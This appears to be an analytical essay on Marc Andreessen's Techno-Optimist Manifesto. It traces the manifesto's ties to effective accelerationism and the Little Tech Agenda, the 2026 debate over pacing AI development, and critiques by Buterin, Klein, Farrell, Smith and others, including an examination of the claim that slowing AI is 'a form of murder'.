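The manifesto never mentions effective accelerationism by name. But the day after it appeared, Meyer (2023) described it as an effective-accelerationist manifesto in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and many others have done the same.

The clearest link is the list of patron saints, which includes the Twitter handles of two of the four founders, Jezos and bayeslord. The political scientist Henry Farrell observes in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that the list begins with Jezos, but the order means little because it is alphabetical by first name, with Twitter handles at the top.

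Andreessen's other statements show that he supports the movement. On 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, he posted "E/acc!" (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). In the Hermitix interview that his firm posted in August 2025, Andreessen and Ellis spent about six minutes on what e/acc means and nearly six more on thermodynamics, life and human progress. So he knows the physical argument, though the manifesto doesn't use it.

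| | e/acc's founders | Andreessen's manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Why accelerate | Physics favours matter that captures more energy | Growth raises living standards |
| Who benefits | Intelligent life, biological or not | People |
| Distant future | Consciousness moves to new hardware and spreads to the stars | At least 50 billion people, who then settle other planets |
| Role of government | Leave markets to adapt, because central control fails | Leave markets free, because they discover and supply what people want |

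Andreessen expects many more human beings, 50 billion in the figure Jones (2023) quotes, while Verdon expects intelligence to outgrow the human body. Andreessen's case against slowing AI is also about people. In Farrell's summary, delay "will cost human lives" and so amounts to "murder".

The manifesto therefore shares e/acc's policies and allegiances, but not its philosophy. If acceleration began to make people worse off, Andreessen would have a reason to stop under his own argument, but e/acc's founders would have none under their argument from physics.

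### Little Tech and Donald Trump

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, turned the manifesto's general hostility to regulation into a political programme. In it, "Little Tech" means start-ups, as opposed to large established companies. Andreessen and Horowitz call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promise to support politicians who favour Little Tech and oppose those who don't, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

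Their main argument concerns regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. They argue that this has led to government-enforced monopolies, and then stagnation, in market after market. The argument is a good reason to oppose rules that protect incumbents, but a weaker reason to oppose rules that exempt small companies or apply only to the most powerful AI systems.

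The agenda also departs from the manifesto. Its stated aim is "American technology supremacy", whereas the manifesto promised abundance for everyone. Andreessen and Horowitz credit long-term government investment in research with part of America's success, which is consistent with the evidence that growth needs ever more researchers. They also concede that productivity growth is lower than it was before the 1970s, despite 50 years of computers and the internet. They treat this as a sign of stagnation caused partly by regulatory capture, but it fits poorly with Andreessen's claim nine months earlier that the techno-capital machine "spirals continuously upward".

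Andreessen, a former Democratic supporter, backed Trump in the 2024 presidential election. He had grown unhappy with the Biden administration's antitrust policy and its regulation of cryptocurrency, in which his firm had invested heavily. The New York Times reported that Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires drove the change. This motive may be consistent with the Little Tech test, because the tax would have covered gains on unsold shares, in which founders and investors hold much of their wealth. The tax would also have cost Andreessen a great deal personally.

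Andreessen's political concerns extend beyond start-ups. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, an interview about Trump, technology and immigration, opens with his warning that the United States is adding a trillion dollars to its national debt every 100 days.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Andreessen's firm has continued to promote acceleration. It re-posted the manifesto podcast with Horowitz and Andreessen in January 2026. It has also hosted a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin on who controls AI acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular.

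In April 2026 the firm posted another interview with Andreessen, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). According to its summary, he thinks both AI utopians and doomers are "too optimistic about the pace of change", because a world of 8 billion people is messy. This forecast is more cautious than the manifesto about how quickly technology will transform society, but someone who expects slow change may want even more to speed it up.

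Within a few months, people at the leading AI companies were asking for the opposite. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

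Andreessen's April interview came before all of this, so it was not a reply. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, did reply. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is also the central charge of the Little Tech Agenda. The charge applies only in part, because Amodei's rules are for companies building the most advanced models, and few start-ups do that. But a start-up that tried to catch up with those companies would eventually have to follow the same rules, with less money to spend on compliance.

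## What critics and defenders make of it

Few critics of the manifesto deny that technology has improved people's lives. They mostly dispute narrower claims, such as that slowing AI is a kind of murder. In *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements, but he rejected accelerationism where AI might endanger humanity. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, says in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, published in Faster, Please!, that he has yet to find "a sentence or even a word" to disagree with.

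Other readers found little new in the essay. 404 Media called it "a mostly tame, libertarian argument", and Karpf, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, asked whether everyone had decided it was 1993 again. This criticism is fair to Andreessen's praise of markets, but not to his claims about AI.

### Faster, or in a better direction?

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, accepts most of the case for growth. He points out that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars look like brief dips on the chart, and he calls the cost of a ten-year delay "incredibly high". He objects that "not just magnitude but also direction matters".

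Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. Buterin agrees that this often happens, but credits "intentional action" rather than "an inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". His examples are the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research.

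Buterin also argues that maximizing profit will not automatically lead to the best directions. Sellers earn money from what a product does for its buyers, not from its effects on everyone else. Suppose, hypothetically, that two inventions each cost $10 million to develop. One would earn $15 million but do $20 million of damage to people who never buy it. The other would earn only $5 million but spare bystanders $100 million worth of illness. An investor looking for profit would fund the first and reject the second.

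Andreessen cites a figure that inventors capture about 2 per cent of the value they create, but this is an average, so it cannot show that the most profitable inventions are also the most beneficial.

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, which would specifically speed up defensive and decentralising technologies. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin would promote technologies that mainly help people protect themselves without relying on a powerful central authority, and discourage those that mainly help people harm others. He credits the core idea to effective altruists, who call it differential technology development.

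One of Buterin's examples is airborne disease. Genetic engineering makes it easier to create dangerous viruses, and a person can already order a custom genetic sequence from a laboratory and receive it within five days. He would therefore speed up work on air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks and open-source vaccines that people could give themselves as a nasal spray. These would work against both natural and engineered diseases and be hard to turn into weapons. They would also reduce the need for governments to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates. He compares them to the water engineering that defeated cholera in the nineteenth century.

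Many technologies, however, are useful for both attack and defense. Research on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine designer or a terrorist. Buterin admits that the boundaries between the categories are unclear and that a technology's role may change over time, but he thinks the principle still holds, much as "freedom" is a useful idea even though people argue about what it covers.

Andreessen has a good reply in Hayek's knowledge problem, which he cites in the manifesto. Hayek argued that useful information is scattered among buyers and sellers, so no central planner knows enough to plan an economy. This reply works well against officials who want to ban whole fields of research based on a guess about where they will lead. It works less well against paying for air filters, because officials can know that people don't want to catch influenza without planning an economy. Andreessen also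 favours particular technologies himself when he says that society should build nuclear fission and fusion plants.

### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

Andreessen makes his most serious accusation in two sentences of the section on intelligence. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI can prevent many deaths, from causes such as car crashes and pandemics.
2. Slowing AI down delays the date when it starts to prevent them.
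3. So "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".
4. Letting people die by keeping a life-saving AI from existing is a form of murder.
5. So slowing AI down is a form of murder.

The idea that delay can kill is sound. Buterin thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious, and he cites slow approvals of Covid tests and of Covid and malaria vaccines. He complains that bioethicists are more troubled by 20 deaths in a failed experiment than by 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment.

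Andreessen concludes that any slowdown causes deaths, but this follows only if going faster causes none, or at least fewer. Meyer raised this point the day after the manifesto was published, asking about the lives that AI might end.

The polio vaccine shows that both haste and delay can kill. In April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine within hours of the announcement that a large trial had succeeded. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 children and killed 10. The government briefly halted vaccination, tightened its safety tests and started again. By Andreessen's reasoning this pause was a form of murder, although it was meant to stop the vaccine from killing children. The pause probably left some children unprotected, but carrying on without better tests would have infected others.

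Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI would save 5 million lives a year, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,600. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average. If they were even roughly right, a delay would need to remove only a small part of the danger to be worthwhile.

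Slowing AI could still be a mistake. Buterin calls the danger speculative, and a delay might not reduce it. A delay could even increase the danger if only the most careful companies slowed down. But Andreessen needs an argument that the danger is negligible, and he doesn't give one in the manifesto. Instead, he says he believes in "not Apocalypse" and lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign".

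Andreessen had argued the point four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a nearly 7,000-word essay that he and Casado discuss in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). The essay describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's well-known rebuttal, after which Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, answered this June essay, though some accounts connect it with the manifesto. Patel was therefore not replying to the murder argument, but his rebuttal is still relevant to it because Andreessen relies on human control of AI in both texts.

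The word "murder" raises a separate problem, because people usually distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. A person who buys a holiday instead of malaria nets may be doing something wrong, but hardly anyone would call it murder.

Andreessen could answer that people who slow AI stop others from helping, which is worse than failing to help. The distinction is fair. A man who blocks an ambulance out of spite is much worse than one who doesn't call it, and "murder" may not be too strong a word for what he does. But a signalman who stops the same ambulance at a level crossing because a train is coming has done nothing wrong, even if the patient dies. People who want to slow AI think they are in the signalman's position. Whether they are depends on whether AI is dangerous, and accusing them of murder assumes that it isn't.

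According to the 404 Media headline, Andreessen calls AI regulation murder, but he wrote "deceleration", not "regulation". Some rules may not slow a technology at all. Safety standards, for example, can make people more willing to fly or buy a car, which gives manufacturers a larger market.

### Politics and the Futurists

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy." His essay is non-partisan in that it endorses no party and says techno-optimists may be left-wing or right-wing. But, as Meyer pointed out, it takes political positions: Andreessen opposes a universal basic income, wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, and calls for society to abandon the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe).

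Ezra Klein called the manifesto's politics "reactionary futurism" in a New York Times column of 26 October 2023, which New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) excerpts at length. Klein means that it combines the reactionary's gloom about modern society with the futurist's excitement about what is coming. The gloom is clear when Andreessen says that people "properly glorified" technology for hundreds of years "until recently", and that a campaign has been demoralizing society for six decades.

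Yet Klein's label describes Andreessen's view of the recent past better than his hopes for the future. A reactionary normally wants to restore an old social order, but Andreessen wants to restore only an old attitude to technology. He lists "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies and says that abundance will give people more choice about how to live.

Klein's point about energy is harder to answer. Andreessen spends several paragraphs on nuclear power but none on solar, wind or batteries, where public policy helped produce what Klein calls "stunning advances". Klein suspects that Andreessen left them out because they would make heroes of the people he treats as villains. Klein accepts that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power, but notes that the industry has also struggled in countries with very different rules. That makes it less likely that bad American ideas were the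 only cause.

Klein also predicts that Andreessen's contempt for so much of society will turn people against growth, which would make the manifesto "accelerationist in affect" but the opposite in practice. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the manifesto's ending. Annoying people matters more than usual for accelerationism, even if the argument is correct, because deliberately pushing technology forward takes research money and building permits, and voters can refuse both. Levin (2024), a more sympathetic critic, thinks Andreessen partly misdiagnoses the problem but welcomes the essay as an antidote to an elite culture that mistakes paralysis for sophistication.

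The most uncomfortable passage paraphrases the Futurist manifesto of 1909 by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto ten years later. Andreessen says that he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" but doesn't name it, though he includes Marinetti in his list of patron saints. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) compares the two passages and shows that the main change is a single word. In one English translation, Marinetti writes that "Poetry must be a violent assault against the unknown forces". Andreessen writes that "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

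Replacing poetry with technology makes Marinetti's line more literal, since a machine can do physical damage and a poem can't. But the target in both versions is the unknown, not other people. Andreessen also leaves out Marinetti's maxim two places later, which glorifies war as "the world's only hygiene". The two men disagree about war, since Andreessen's "ultimate moral defense" of markets is that they give peaceful work to people who would otherwise raise armies.

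The paraphrase shows that Andreessen likes the Futurists' romantic view of struggle and conquest, which he repeats in lines such as "We are the apex predator". He also showed poor judgment, or a wish to provoke, by naming a founder of Italian fascism as a patron saint without explaining which of the man's ideas he rejected.

The borrowed line is not good evidence that Andreessen is a fascist. Fascists wanted a dictatorship and put the nation above the individual. Andreessen names "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism" as enemies and writes that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". He also says that technology is indifferent to race and religion. A reader could suspect that he doesn't mean it, but would need evidence other than the borrowed line.

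### Faith and self-interest

Several critics read the manifesto as a religious text. Henry Farrell, who counted 113 uses of "We believe", called it a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress" in The Economist. The historian Adam Tooze, on a Foreign Policy podcast in November 2023, also compared the refrain to Christian statements of faith and described the essay as an American "faith-based view of history". In Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell extends the comparison to the wider movement, writing that markets and AI have become "objects of worship".

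A creed can still be true, and most of Andreessen's statements are ordinary claims that people can check, such as that markets reduce poverty. He also says he believes in testing ideas empirically. The comparison to a creed is most accurate for his claims about what will always be true, since no evidence could establish that the upward spiral will never end or that people will always control technology.

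Other critics point to a financial motive. Tooze thinks the essay represents the interests of a small elite of venture capitalists. Max Read, who also accuses Andreessen of inverting Land, sees the essay as a product of the venture capital industry's decline. In a passage that Ganz quotes, Read writes that after a decade of failures people no longer see venture investing as "credible or reliable", while economists increasingly prefer industrial policy. He writes that an investor in that position might "grumble about all the people holding him back".

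Read's theory was plausible in October 2023, but later events count against it as an explanation of Andreessen's beliefs. Investment in AI has since surged, and his firm was still promoting the manifesto in 2026. If decline had produced those beliefs, the boom should have weakened them. The theory may still explain the manifesto's resentful tone.

Andreessen would profit from lighter regulation whether or not it is good for everyone else, so his interest in it does not refute his argument. Testing the argument requires evidence about the effects of regulation. He quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who feed people out of self-interest, so he could say that his own interest serves the public too.

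Motive matters more when a writer asks for trust instead of giving evidence, as Andreessen often does. For example, he asserts without argument that machines will always serve people. Readers have reason to discount such assurances from someone who stands to gain. The comparison with the baker is also limited, because citizens often can't avoid a deregulated technology they dislike the way a customer can switch bakeries.

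### The defenders' case

Buterin lists the responses by economists Noah Smith, Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans as the "more positive" ones. Smith endorsed the manifesto as a blast of enthusiasm that people needed after the gloomy 2010s. But he then offered his own, more defensible version of techno-optimism in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*.

Smith accepts that discoveries have probably become more expensive, but he does not conclude that progress must slow. He argues that companies do too little research because inventors keep so little of the value they create. Andreessen claims that this makes innovation philanthropic. Smith replies that philanthropy is "wildly insufficient" to solve most social problems, and that innovation for its own sake is no better at producing enough technology. Because society does too little research, he expects further spending on it to bring large returns,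 and he argues that a richer world can afford the rising cost.

This is a better argument for pushing technology forward than any in the manifesto, but governments would do much of the pushing. Smith therefore removes several items from Andreessen's list of enemies. Governments paid for the Human Genome Project and helped create the internet. Even monopolies can be useful, since Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, belonged to one that could afford research with no quick return. Smith also defends bureaucracy, because a competent agency could approve a building project faster than courts can resolve the lawsuits that American environmental law now allows.

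Smith defends sustainability with a story about a small band of people who live on fruit. They learn to cook and eat the seeds, and for a while they have more food. But no new trees grow, and eventually they go hungry. His solution is for them to learn to plant some of the seeds, not to give up cooking. Sustainability in this sense requires more technology, and Andreessen should want it if he wants growth to last forever.

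Smith also separates two kinds of optimism that the manifesto conflates. Optimists may expect technology to keep advancing, or expect its advances to make life better. They can think either outcome will happen whatever people do, or only if people choose the right policies. Smith thinks policy matters for both, while Andreessen thinks people must act to keep technology advancing but treats the benefits as more or less automatic.

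Smith's example of surveillance counts against that. Americans use networked cameras to watch their pets and make videos, while the Chinese state also uses them to watch its citizens. Smith hopes societies will generally learn to use technology well, but admits China is a "stern challenge" to his optimism. Andreessen has the same problem. He warns that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals, making everyone worse off", which means technology can also strengthen autocracies.
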